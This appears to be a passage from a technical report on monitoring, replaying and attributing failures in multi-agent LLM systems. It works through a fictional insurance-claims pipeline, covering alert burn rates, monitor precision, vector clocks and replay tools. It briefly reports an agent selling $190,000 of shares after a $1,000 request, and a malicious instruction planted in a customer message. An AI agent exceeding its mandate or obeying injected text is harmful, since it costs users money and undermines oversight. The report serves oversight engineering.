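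*The Site Reliability Workbook* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2018) describes a service level objective as a target level for a service's reliability. Suppose the insurer wants 99% of claims finished within five minutes, measured over 30 days. The other 1% is its error budget, so with 300,000 claims in that period, 3,000 can be late.

An obvious rule would raise an alert whenever the late share exceeds 1%. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of the same workbook, shows why this works badly. With a target of 99.9% and a ten-minute window, a team could receive 144 alerts a day, ignore them all and still meet its monthly target. Google recommends alerting on the burn rate instead:

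burn rate = observed share of bad events ÷ allowed share

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 10, it lasts three days. To choose a threshold, the team decides how much of the budget it is willing to lose before someone hears about it. Losing 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour means a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 hours ÷ 1 hour, or 14.4. Google's suggested starting values give these alerts for the claims system:

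| Budget spent | Window | Burn rate | Late claims | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 60 of about 417 | Page an engineer now |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 150 of 2,500 | Page an engineer now |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 300 of 30,000 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Suppose the model provider slows down at 14:00 and 20% of claims start to take more than five minutes, when hardly any did before. The burn rate is then 20, which would exhaust the month's budget in a day and a half. The share of late claims over the past hour passes 14.4% after about 43 minutes, when about 60 claims have been late. The page arrives up to five minutes after that, because the software can't count a claim as late until five minutes have passed. If every claim had slowed down, the share would have passed the threshold in under nine minutes.

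Google also requires the burn rate over the past five minutes to exceed 14.4, so the alert stops about five minutes after the provider recovers. An alert based only on the hourly average could continue for up to an hour after the recovery, because the average would still include the bad period.

These thresholds suit speed better than correctness. Suppose the insurer also sets a target of 99.5% correct payments and checks 100 random claims a day, or about four an hour. A single wrong claim makes that hour's error share 25% and its burn rate 50, which is enough to page an engineer. Google describes the same problem in services with little traffic. Its suggestions include longer windows and artificial requests, which for the insurer would be invented claims with known answers. Google also warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect only real users. For sampled correctness,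 the insurer probably can't do better than windows of several weeks.

Loose targets cause the opposite problem. If a team's target is for its agents to get 80% of tasks right, the allowed error rate is 20%, and even a complete failure has a burn rate of only 5, which is too low to trigger either of the paging alerts above. Google gives a similar warning about services with a 90% target. The problem matters more for agents because their success rates are often in this range. The best model in *CRM-Agent-Bench* reached 83.6%.

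### How many alerts can people review?

Burn rates show that something is wrong with the system as a whole. The insurer also wants to catch individual wrong claims, so it installs a monitor that reads each claim before payment and flags the suspicious ones. Suppose that 50 of the day's 10,000 claims are wrong, and that the monitor catches 80% of them and falsely flags 2% of the rest:

- Wrong claims that it flags: 50 × 0.80 = 40
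- Correct claims that it flags: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199
- Total alerts: 239

Only 40 of the 239 alerts, or 17%, are real. That share is the monitor's precision. Its recall is 80%, so ten wrong claims still get through. At ten minutes per alert, the reviews take about 40 hours a day, a full day's work for five people.

Most of this review work comes from the 2% false-flag rate. Halving that rate would save more than 16 hours of review a day. Catching all 50 wrong claims instead of 40 would add less than two hours and raise precision to only 20%. Improving the agents lowers precision, because real errors become rarer while the false alarms remain. If the agents made only 25 errors a day, the same monitor would flag 20 of them and about 200 correct claims, for a precision of 9%.

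Low precision can still be worth the cost. If a typical wrong claim loses $3,600, as the leak claim does, catching 40 a day saves $144,000 a day. If it loses $50, catching them saves $2,000, which just covers 40 hours of work at $50 an hour.

Five reviewers working eight hours without a break can handle 240 alerts a day, one more than the monitor produces, so 30 extra alerts on a single day would take them a month to clear. Four reviewers can handle 192, so the queue would grow by 47 a day and hold almost five days of work after 20 days. Reid and colleagues list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as a risk of multi-agent systems. If the payer holds every flagged claim until someone has reviewed it, 199 customers with correct claims wait each day, and a longer queue makes them wait longer. The review can't stop a payment unless the payer holds the claim.

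Reviewers also change their behaviour when most alerts are false. Google says that people who receive too many pages begin to second-guess, skim or ignore them, and sometimes miss a real one. Automation bias has the opposite effect, and a reviewer of flagged claims may experience both, since the agents are right in 83% of the cases. As a precaution, the reviewer can read the invoice amount before seeing the agent's figure, although this makes each review longer.

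Years ago, the team behind Bigtable, one of Google's databases, received so many alerts that its engineers spent much of their time sorting them and often missed the problems that affected users. The team's target was based on average response time, which the slowest 5% of requests drove up. The team turned off email alerts and temporarily moved its target to the 75th percentile, which ignores the slowest quarter of requests. Google says the break gave engineers time to fix the underlying faults. The change lowered the team's standard, but alerts that nobody had time to read weren't protecting anyone either. An insurer couldn't ignore a quarter of its payments in the same way.

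Any alerting rule involves trade-offs of this kind. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* notes that a team can't combine perfect precision, perfect recall, instant detection and an instant all-clear without being overwhelmed by alerts.

### Sorting alerts by severity

Under Google's test, an alert should page a person only if the problem is urgent, the person can do something about it, and the response requires thought. If the response is always the same, software should carry it out. Other problems can go in a ticket or on a dashboard.

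Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, offer a finer scale for agents, which they adapted from a US military safety standard. The examples here apply it to the claims system:

| Level | Meaning | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process is no longer trustworthy | Stop automated work and call a person | The payer sends money for claims that the assessor rejected |
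| L2, critical | A result is materially wrong | A person reviews it before anyone relies on it | The amount comes from a quote and an invoice disagrees |
| L3, marginal | A result is worse than it should be but usable | People check samples | The record lacks the plumber's phone number |
| L4, negligible | Hardly any effect | Software handles it | One model call needed a retry |

The levels reduce the reviewers' work only if someone assigns them well. A rule that treats every mismatch between documents as L2 would catch the leak claim but also flag claims where the final bill was $5 below the quote. The insurer would have to set a minimum difference and accept that errors below it would reach customers.

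### A test of severity sorting on 220 synthetic runs

Boston and colleagues tested their method on a system that reads financial documents for an audit. They generated 120 sets of ten documents for fictional manufacturing companies. A hundred of the sets each contained one planted error, such as a wrong total, a mismatched quantity or a date out of sequence, at one of four levels of difficulty, and the other twenty contained none. The system also processed an error-free version of each of the hundred, for a total of 220 runs.

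The system had two known faults. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents never received any others to compare. As a result, the system reported no problems in any document, including those with planted errors.

Eight monitors then examined the system's telemetry. Some used fixed rules, and others used z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. The z-score monitors usually flagged values more than two standard deviations away. The researchers grouped the monitors by scope. Within-run monitors looked at the documents in one run, cross-run monitors compared a run with the others, and a structural monitor checked whether the system had processed every document on its list.

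They also measured how much the number of findings varied from run to run, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A value of 0 means that every run produced the same number. The main results were:

| Scope | Findings | Average per run | Coefficient of variation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run (one monitor) | 10,057 | 45.7 | 0.02 | All L3 |
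| Cross-run (two monitors) | 97 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 23 L2, 74 L3 |
| Structural (one monitor) | 220 | 1.0 | 0.00 | All L2 |

Two other within-run monitors added 79 findings, all L3, for a total of 10,453. The system sent the 243 L2 findings to people and the 10,210 L3 findings to automatic tracking. Boston and colleagues describe this as a 43-fold reduction in what analysts have to review.

That figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Of the 243 findings that went to people, 220 came from a flaw in the simulator, which counted hidden macOS files and so expected 20 documents where there were ten. The researchers disclose this and calculate that the reduction would be 445-fold without the monitor that raised those findings. But the counts at each severity level are exactly what the severities they had suggested for each monitor in advance would produce, so the reduction appears to follow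 from those labels. It doesn't show that the method can tell serious findings from trivial ones, which a reviewer sorting 239 flagged claims would need it to do.

The labels also kept the most useful findings from reaching people. The monitor with 10,057 findings had detected that the system was treating every document as an invoice, one of its two real faults. All of these findings were labelled L3, so none went to a person for investigation. An engineer would presumably notice 46 identical findings on every run, but only because of their number, which the severity rule ignores. A better rule would group identical findings and send one example to a person.

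Boston and colleagues also argue that variation shows which kind of monitor produced a finding, even when nobody knows which runs contain errors. Their counts don't support this well. One of the within-run monitors missing from the table above produced 61 findings in 59 runs, with a coefficient of about 1.7, higher than the cross-run figure. Rare findings tend to have high coefficients at any scope. The paper's description of its method also lists one of the two cross-run monitors, which measures how processing time is spread across stages, as a within-run monitor. If that is correct, all the remaining cross-run findings are L2, instead of 24%.

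Those 23 findings may not all reflect faults. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag about five of 220 healthy runs by chance. Boston and colleagues don't report the results of any investigation into the 23.

In the most informative result, the monitors' findings looked the same for runs with planted errors and clean runs across the hundred pairs. Boston and colleagues had expected variation to separate the two. They conclude that the system's larger faults masked the planted errors. When a system reads every document with the wrong template, it produces the same warnings whether or not one of the amounts is wrong.

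Masking is plausible, but the monitors may have been unable to detect such errors even without it. They measured things like the completeness of the extracted fields, the system's confidence and the time each stage took. The leak claim would have passed all of these checks, since its record was complete and took the usual time to process. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to repair the system and repeat the 220 runs. They predict that the many L3 findings would then almost disappear and that the cross-run monitors would begin to detect missed errors, but they haven't tested this.

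The experiment tested only one system and used no production data. Its monitors included no LLM judges, which many real deployments use. Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, which also publishes material on agent reliability, so they may have a commercial interest in the method. Their advice to install monitoring early still seems right for faults like the invoice template. A fixed rule found that fault on every run, whereas a monitor that only compares runs with one another can't detect a fault they all share.

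## How can a past failure be reconstructed?

An investigator can reconstruct a failure at four levels. A timeline lists what happened and when. An influence graph shows which events could have affected which others. The state of each agent shows what it had to work with at each step. A replay runs the recorded task again. Each level needs more records than the one before:

| Level | Records it needs | What it adds in the leak claim |
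|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Time-stamped logs | The bank accepted $6,000 at 14:02:07, 55 seconds after the claim opened |
| Influence graph | Parent identifiers, links, versions of shared files | The $6,000 goes back through the assessor to a record that the document reader filled in from the quote |
| State | Context, memory, files and settings at each step | The document reader had both prices in its context when it chose one |
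| Replay | Every model and tool response, and the code that ran | With $2,600 in the record, the later steps pay $2,400 |

Reading log entries in time order is sometimes enough to find the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues print the log of a failed refund. At 10:21:03.458 the policy agent approves the refund. Three milliseconds later, the log records a warning that the policy agent's output has a field named "reason" instead of "refund_reason_code". At 10:21:03.782 the refund service rejects the tool agent's request because that code is missing.

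The log for the leak claim contains no warning, so its timeline shows only a normal payment. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that even detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

### When clocks give the wrong order

Each machine stamps events with its own clock. If the tool agent's clock ran half a second slow in the refund example, the rejection would carry the time 10:21:03.282 and appear to come before the policy agent's output. An engineer would then probably investigate the wrong agent first.

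The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a way to order events without clocks in 1978. His "happened before" relation, written a → b, has three rules, which *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) restates:

1. If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. In that case, no chain of messages could have carried information between them.

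Lamport also gave each process a counter, which goes up with every event and is sent with every message. The numbers always rise along a chain of messages, but a lower number doesn't prove that an event could have influenced one with a higher number. Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. According to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026), Fidge and Mattern invented them independently in 1988–89.

A vector clock has one counter for each agent. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) gives the update rules. An agent adds 1 to its own counter at every event and attaches the whole vector to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it adds 1 to its own counter and sets each of the others to the larger of its current value and the value in the message. Event a happened before event b (a → b) exactly when no entry of a's vector is larger than the same entry of b's and at least one is smaller.

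Suppose the document reader in the leak claim checks its work after the handoff and notices the invoice. It logs a correction but doesn't send it to anyone. Its clock also runs four seconds slow.

| Event | Clock time | Lamport number | Vector (reader, assessor, payer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader fills in the record | 14:01:40 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Reader sends it to the assessor | 14:01:41 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
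| Assessor receives it | 14:01:46 | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| Assessor sends its approval | 14:02:03 | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
| Payer receives the approval | 14:02:04 | 5 | (2, 2, 1) |
| Payer completes the transfer | 14:02:07 | 6 | (2, 2, 2) |
| Reader logs the correction | 14:02:05 | 3 | (3, 0, 0) |

The vector timestamps show that the payer could not have known about the correction when it made the payment. The correction is at (3, 0, 0) and the payment at (2, 2, 2). The first entry is larger for the correction and the other two are larger for the payment, so the events are concurrent. The original record, at (1, 0, 0), did happen before the payment. Clock time alone makes it look as if the payer ignored the correction, which came two seconds before the payment, and the Lamport numbers, 3 for the correction and 6 for the payment, are consistent with that reading.

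The vectors are enough to decide whether the payer misbehaved, but they don't show which of the two events came first in real time. As *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) points out, one operation can finish before another begins without any information passing between them. The investigator would need accurate clocks if a contract required the insurer to stop payments within a second of any correction.

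For a simple chain like this one, the parent links in the trace already give the order. Vector clocks are more useful when agents exchange messages across several tasks, because no single tree covers them all. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) attaches vector clocks to every message so a program can check rules while the agents run. The vectors grow with the system, so 20 copies of the document reader need 20 counters.

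### Influence through shared files

Lamport's rules cover messages, but the document readers also influence each other through their shared notes on suppliers. Suppose the records of that file look like this:

| Time | Event | Version |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:10 | Copy 3 writes a wrong note about the plumber's chain | 41 |
| Tuesday 09:02 | Copy 8 reads the file | 41 |
| Tuesday 09:05 | Copy 12 corrects the note | 42 |
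| Tuesday 09:06 | Copy 5 reads an old copy of the file | 41 |

The version shows that copy 5 didn't have the corrected note, although an investigator who saw only the times would assume it did. Copy 5's mistakes after 09:06 may therefore come from Monday's note.

Such a record of where data came from is called provenance. It can extend the vector clocks to files if the program treats each write as sending a message and each read as receiving it. Suppose the first entry in each vector is for copy 3 and the second is for copy 8. Copy 3's vector is (7, 0) when it writes the note, and the program stores that vector with version 41 of the file. If copy 8's vector is (0, 4) before it reads the file, it becomes (7, 5) on reading it. Everything copy 8 does afterwards then comes after Monday's note in the influence graph.

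A hash of the contents usually identifies the version, but if someone restores an old text, two writes have the same hash. A version number from the file store avoids this problem. The file watcher in Vispute and Kadam's design records changes to files but not reads, so it would show when the note changed but not which copies had read it.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a framework in which agents coordinate only through such records. Agents read and change a shared graph of objects instead of sending each other instructions, and the log names the event that triggered each change. In a demonstration, agents researched three fictional companies and produced 671 events, including 103 model calls. A reader can trace a claim, such as one company's 28% revenue growth, back to the model call that produced it and to the source document.

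Nakajima describes this provenance as total, but a trigger isn't always what shaped the result. In the claims system, a new claim, not the note, would trigger copy 8's work.

### Event logs and checkpoints

An investigator can follow the influence graph back to the step where the quote's price entered the record. To understand why the document reader chose that price, the investigator needs the reader's state at that moment. The state might show that the program that prepares documents had removed the page headings, including the word "Quote", leaving the model with two price lists from the same plumber and little to tell them apart. In that case, the fix should be made in that program rather than in the model's instructions.

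A system can save its state as an event log or as checkpoints. An event log stores every change in order, and a program rebuilds the state at any step by applying the changes from the beginning. A checkpoint is a copy of the whole state at one moment. It is quicker to restore but takes more space.

Vispute and Kadam note that each checkpoint in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, repeats everything in the checkpoints before it. If each of a claim's 40 model calls adds 2 kilobytes, an event log takes 80 kilobytes, while checkpoints after every call take 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 40), or 1,640 kilobytes. An event log with a checkpoint after every tenth call takes 280 kilobytes, and a program applies at most nine changes to reconstruct any step.

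A checkpoint has to include the agent's files as well as its context, or the restored agent's context would not match its files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and the state of its working folder before each model decision. These checkpoints were designed to let an agent go back and try again during a task, but an investigator could also use them afterwards.

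With several agents, the checkpoints also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the assessor's checkpoint has the vector (2, 1, 0) and the document reader's has (1, 0, 0). The assessor's checkpoint includes a record received from the document reader, but the document reader's checkpoint was taken before it sent that record. The system was never in this combined state, and agents restarted from it could process the claim twice.

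### Replaying recorded answers

The most reliable way to replay a past run is to rerun the agents' code and supply the recorded response wherever the code would call a model or a tool. If the code is unchanged and the records cover every outside input, the replay will match the original run.

ActiveGraph finds each recorded response by a hash of the full request. Its strict mode compares the replayed events with the recorded ones and stops at the first difference. Code that reads the clock or generates its own random numbers will usually fail this check, because those values aren't in the record. Nakajima reran the 671-event demonstration and got the same counts. The demonstration uses prepared answers from the start, so it tests the replay mechanism rather than the recording of a live system.

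Finding recorded responses by request alone can also return the wrong response when a request is repeated. The payer may ask the bank twice whether a transfer has cleared and get "pending" the first time and "cleared" the second. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) avoids this by numbering the calls, so that the second call gets the second recorded answer. Its tool raises an error if the code makes more or fewer calls than before. But it doesn't detect a change of order that leaves the counts the same, and it doesn't record parallel tool calls. Both gaps matter for a system where three document readers work at once.

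Chronicle can also run new code at chosen steps and serve recorded answers everywhere else. The insurer could give the payer a new rule that blocks a payment when the invoice doesn't match the approved amount. It would replay the leak claim from the record up to the payer, then run the new code with a stand-in for the bank.

Chawla and Koul tested this on six small incidents. In one, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, after a request for about $1,000. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. They wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated models, so the results mainly show that the mechanism works.

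They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and their tests caught 51. Another 110 did not change what the tools did with the recorded input, and 31 changed only details that the tests deliberately ignored. None of the undetected changes let the original harmful action through. But each recording tests only one input, so a replay of the leak claim can show that the new rule stops a $6,200 quote but not that it stops a quote in another currency.

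The names of replay features can be misleading. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder whose "exact" mode only reports whether the original run had a fixed software environment and a seed (a starting value for random choices) on every model call, without running anything. A separate "mocked" mode reruns the recorded command with the recorded answers. *NovaFabric* doesn't guarantee exact replay of calls to hosted models, and treats sending the same prompt a month later as a new experiment.

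### Why a new model call may give a different answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks among them. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

Rerunning a model on the same input often gives a different result, even with settings that should remove all randomness. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks with such settings, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Some models don't offer these settings. For example, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 users can't choose the temperature.

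The variation begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first sum, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why the order changes. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The insurer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model.

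The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs pick different words, every later token is generated from different text.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 setups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With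 32-bit numbers, it fell to 0 on the competition and 0.12 points on the larger set.

The two sources disagree about part of the explanation. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the timing of parallel threads. But when Thinking Machines multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a highly parallel processor, the results were identical each time. Changing the batch size did change the result. This is fairly strong evidence that batch size is the main cause on a single server. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, so their measurements also fit this explanation.

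The problem is also fixable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers with standard software and one answer with software that keeps the order fixed. The fix makes the model somewhat slower. An insurer that runs its own model could choose to accept the slowdown, but the provider makes that choice for a hosted model.

### Stable averages and unstable cases

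Some studies find little variation between repeated runs. *MemCode* (2026) repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature 0, and the scores stayed within 0.84 percentage points of each other. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21% over three complete reruns.

But these are averages over many tasks, and an investigator has only one. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks in 12 configurations, for 60,000 attempts in total. The overall score varied between benchmark runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Results on individual tasks were much less stable. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once and only 15.5% every time. So for about 37% of tasks, five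 attempts would include both successes and failures.

That agent ran at temperature 1.0, but runs at temperature 0 also varied. The runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, so a rerun of the leak claim could diverge from the original well before the step under investigation.

A rerun that fails again may not reproduce the original failure. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), clinical agents handled each case five times. In 38 of these five-run groups, the agents placed different orders for the same patient but the pass-or-fail result stayed the same, and in 36 of the 38, every run failed. An investigator who looked only at the result would have concluded that the failure was reproducible.

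Some differences don't matter, though. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) distinguishes variation in a model's output from variation in the process that depends on it. If ten reruns word the approval differently but all pay $6,000, the insurer has reproduced the outcome it cares about. Close decisions are harder to reproduce. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model was almost certain that the quote was the right document, most reruns would probably repeat the mistake.

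### What a new run can't restore

The original model may no longer exist, because a provider can retire it or change it without changing its name. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), a study by Chen and others found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Investigators can still read a retired model's recorded answers, but they can't test how it would have answered a slightly different question.

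The prompt may also contain text the insurer didn't write. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines system prompts, the standing instructions at the start of a model's context, that include the current date without showing it to the user. The date affected the answers, and when the researchers kept it fixed, the model they tested returned identical outputs. An auditor who reruns the leak claim five weeks later with the new date is therefore using a different prompt.

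Ordinary software changes too. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) traced 21.9% of 385 faults in agent software to changes in the outside software that the agents depended on. The insurer can limit this problem by storing the exact version of every package.

It has less control over websites and other organisations. By the time of the audit, the plumber may have changed the prices on its website, and the bank will already have moved the money. Zhuang and colleagues can restore an agent's working folder but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. To avoid repeating those actions, they restore the earlier steps from the log instead of running them again. A recorded web page shows what the agent saw, but not what it would have found by clicking a different link.

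### Correcting one step and rerunning the rest

In a counterfactual replay, an investigator changes one step and lets the agents continue from there. In the leak claim, the investigator changes the amount in the record from $6,200 to $2,600 and reruns the assessor and the payer with a stand-in for the bank. The two agents pay $2,400 in the replay.

One such run is weak evidence, because the assessor might have opened the invoice this time even with the wrong amount in the record. The investigator has to run both versions many times. Suppose 97 of 100 corrected runs pay $2,400, and only 4 of 100 uncorrected runs do. The 95% confidence intervals are about 92–99% and 2–10%, so the correction clearly makes the $2,400 payment more likely. With only five corrected runs, even five successes would be compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

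The corrected run may also make calls that have no recorded response, for example if the assessor now looks up a different policy clause. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends setting a rule in advance for handling such calls and resetting any simulated data between attempts.

An investigator who doesn't know which step to correct can test each one in turn. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, keeps the steps before the chosen one as they were, asks the model to make that decision again and lets the rest of the run follow. In the leak claim, the results might be:

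| Step the model decides again | Wrong payments in 100 reruns |
|---|---|
| B2: read the quote | 20 |
| B4: fill in the record | 20 |
| C3: approve the claim | 96 |
| D1: run the payer | 100 |

B2 looks as important as B4 only because every rerun from B2 also repeats B4. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, a new decision no longer prevents the failure.

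When a late step rescues a few runs, the rule's answer can depend on the number of reruns, which it shouldn't. Here, four rescues in 100 reruns are just enough for the interval at C3 to exclude zero, so the rule selects the approval. With 20 reruns, it would almost always select B4. Requiring a minimum effect, such as rescuing half the runs, would give B4 in both cases.

Some failures need two mistakes. Suppose a payment goes wrong only if the document reader takes the wrong price and the assessor also fails to check it, and that each mistake happens independently in 30% of reruns. With both original mistakes held in place, the payment is always wrong. With one held, it is wrong 30% of the time, and with neither, 9%. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average the effect of a step over every order in which the steps could be held in place:

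½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

Each of the two mistakes gets a share of 0.455, and together they account for the whole increase from 9% to 100%. In an artificial system with this structure, Shah's method estimated their shares as 0.44 and 0.45.

Shah tested the method only on artificial systems where the cause was known in advance, and excluded tools with real side effects. The tests therefore don't show how often such methods find the right step in real failures. These methods also take a lot of computation. One hundred reruns from each of 40 steps would require 4,000 partial runs for a single claim, so an investigator would normally use the trace to choose a few candidate steps first.

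### Making a long record readable

Even a small system can produce too many events to read through, so some tools show only the differences between two runs. ActiveGraph can branch a run at any event, reuse the earlier part without new model calls, and list the objects that differ at the end. If the insurer corrected the leak claim on a branch, the list would start with the amount in the record and end with the payment.

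Shah's tool produces a report that names the step most likely to have caused the failure. The report also shows the outcomes of the reruns and the context the agent had at that step. In Shah's example, that context includes a malicious instruction in a customer's message. Reading this report should be much faster than reading the whole trace, but neither Shah nor Nakajima tested whether these displays help engineers find causes sooner or more accurately. A clear report could also make people too confident in a wrong answer.

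### Are agents easier to reproduce than ordinary services?

In their survey of agent operations, Wang and colleagues argue that operators often have more control over agent systems than over traditional systems built from many small services, because recorded data can reproduce an agent's execution state at a given moment.

Between model calls, much of an agent's state is text and files, which a program can save and restore. By contrast, an ordinary service may have its state spread across the memory of many running processes, with requests still in progress.

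But restoring the state doesn't reproduce what happens next. Ordinary code usually does the same thing again when it receives the same inputs in the same order, but a model may not. Chawla and Koul point out that engineers also have established tools for recording and replaying ordinary programs. A system of several agents also has the same problems with messages in transit and outside databases as any other distributed service.

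Wang and colleagues don't compare the two kinds of system experimentally. In their test of detection and repair, the remaining failures were irreversible harmful actions that agents had completed before the next monitoring checkpoint. Their claim seems right for inspecting an agent at a chosen step but wrong for rerunning it from that step.

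## How well do reconstructions find the cause?

In published tests, software identifies the agent responsible in roughly half to two thirds of failures. It finds the exact step less often. The best methods of 2026 found it in about 24% to 43% of longer runs, compared with 14% in the first benchmark a year earlier, but the tests differ too much to treat this as a measured improvement. Experts disagree about the correct answer in some cases, and some harm has no single cause.

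### Which step counts as the cause?

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. A failed run often contains several mistakes, so a benchmark needs a rule for choosing one as the cause. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports 295 separate failures in 44 failed runs of a single system, or nearly seven per run.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. In symbols, let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the run after someone corrects what agent i did at step t. The pair (i, t) is a decisive error when

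Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

and the cause is the decisive pair with the smallest t.

In the leak claim, the document reader's mistake at B4 is decisive, because the payer would have sent the correct $2,400 if the record had contained $2,600. The assessor's approval at C3 is also decisive, since opening the invoice would have exposed the error. B4 came first, so it counts as the cause.

The formal definition also corrects the steps that follow the corrected one. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even if the agents later recovered from it. Barke and colleagues found such a case in Zhang's data. The label marked a failure that the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, got around by giving the work to a different agent. The error that the agents didn't recover from came later, when the orchestrator made up a file path. Barke's team therefore looks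 for the first failure from which the agents don't recover.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also consider whose job it was to catch the mistake. If a later agent was explicitly responsible for checking something and missed the error, they count the missed check as the decisive step, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the assessor's instructions say to compare every amount with the invoice, the decisive step is the assessor's at C3 under Chen's rule, but the document reader's at B4 under Zhang's. The insurer would probably want to fix both, but a tool that gives one answer would score zero on a benchmark that counts only the other as correct.

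### The 2025 starting point

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed attempts to answer real-world questions. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for that question, and the logs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Those logs have up to 130 steps.

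Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then tried to find them in three ways. It read the whole log at once, it went through the log one step at a time until it saw a mistake, or it repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Averaged over both groups of runs, with and without the correct answer to the original question, the results were:

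| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and the 14.2% accuracy in identifying the step where the failure originated come from two different methods, although the paper's abstract attributes both to "the best method". Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the agent, presumably because responsibility depends on what the other agents were doing, but it did worse than guessing at identifying the step.

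The two methods can be combined by first choosing an agent from the whole log and then examining only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One logs, this found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for going through every step, but it used nearly nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

An approximate answer is easier to get. On the same logs, reading the whole log at once located the error to within five steps 43% of the time, which could save an investigator a lot of reading in a log of 100 steps. All three methods also identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. This is weak evidence because it comes from one system with five agents, but a team deciding which agent to improve first needs only the totals to be right.

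### Results from 2026

Chen and colleagues recorded 220 failures from Magentic-One, an automatic team builder and a coding agent. Their judge was an agent that could look up parts of the record as needed. When it knew the correct answer to the original task, it found the right component in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy to 33.3%, but this gain was only six failures and could be due to chance. Without the correct answer, step accuracy was 26.1%, or 27.6% with reruns.

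Barke and colleagues give the judge a list of the rules the run broke. Their software writes checks based on the tools' formats, any written policy and the earlier steps of the run, then applies them to each step. In their example, an agent says a shop has 11 T-shirts available, and a check recounts the shirts in the tool's response. In the leak claim, a check could compare the amount in the record with the amount in each document.

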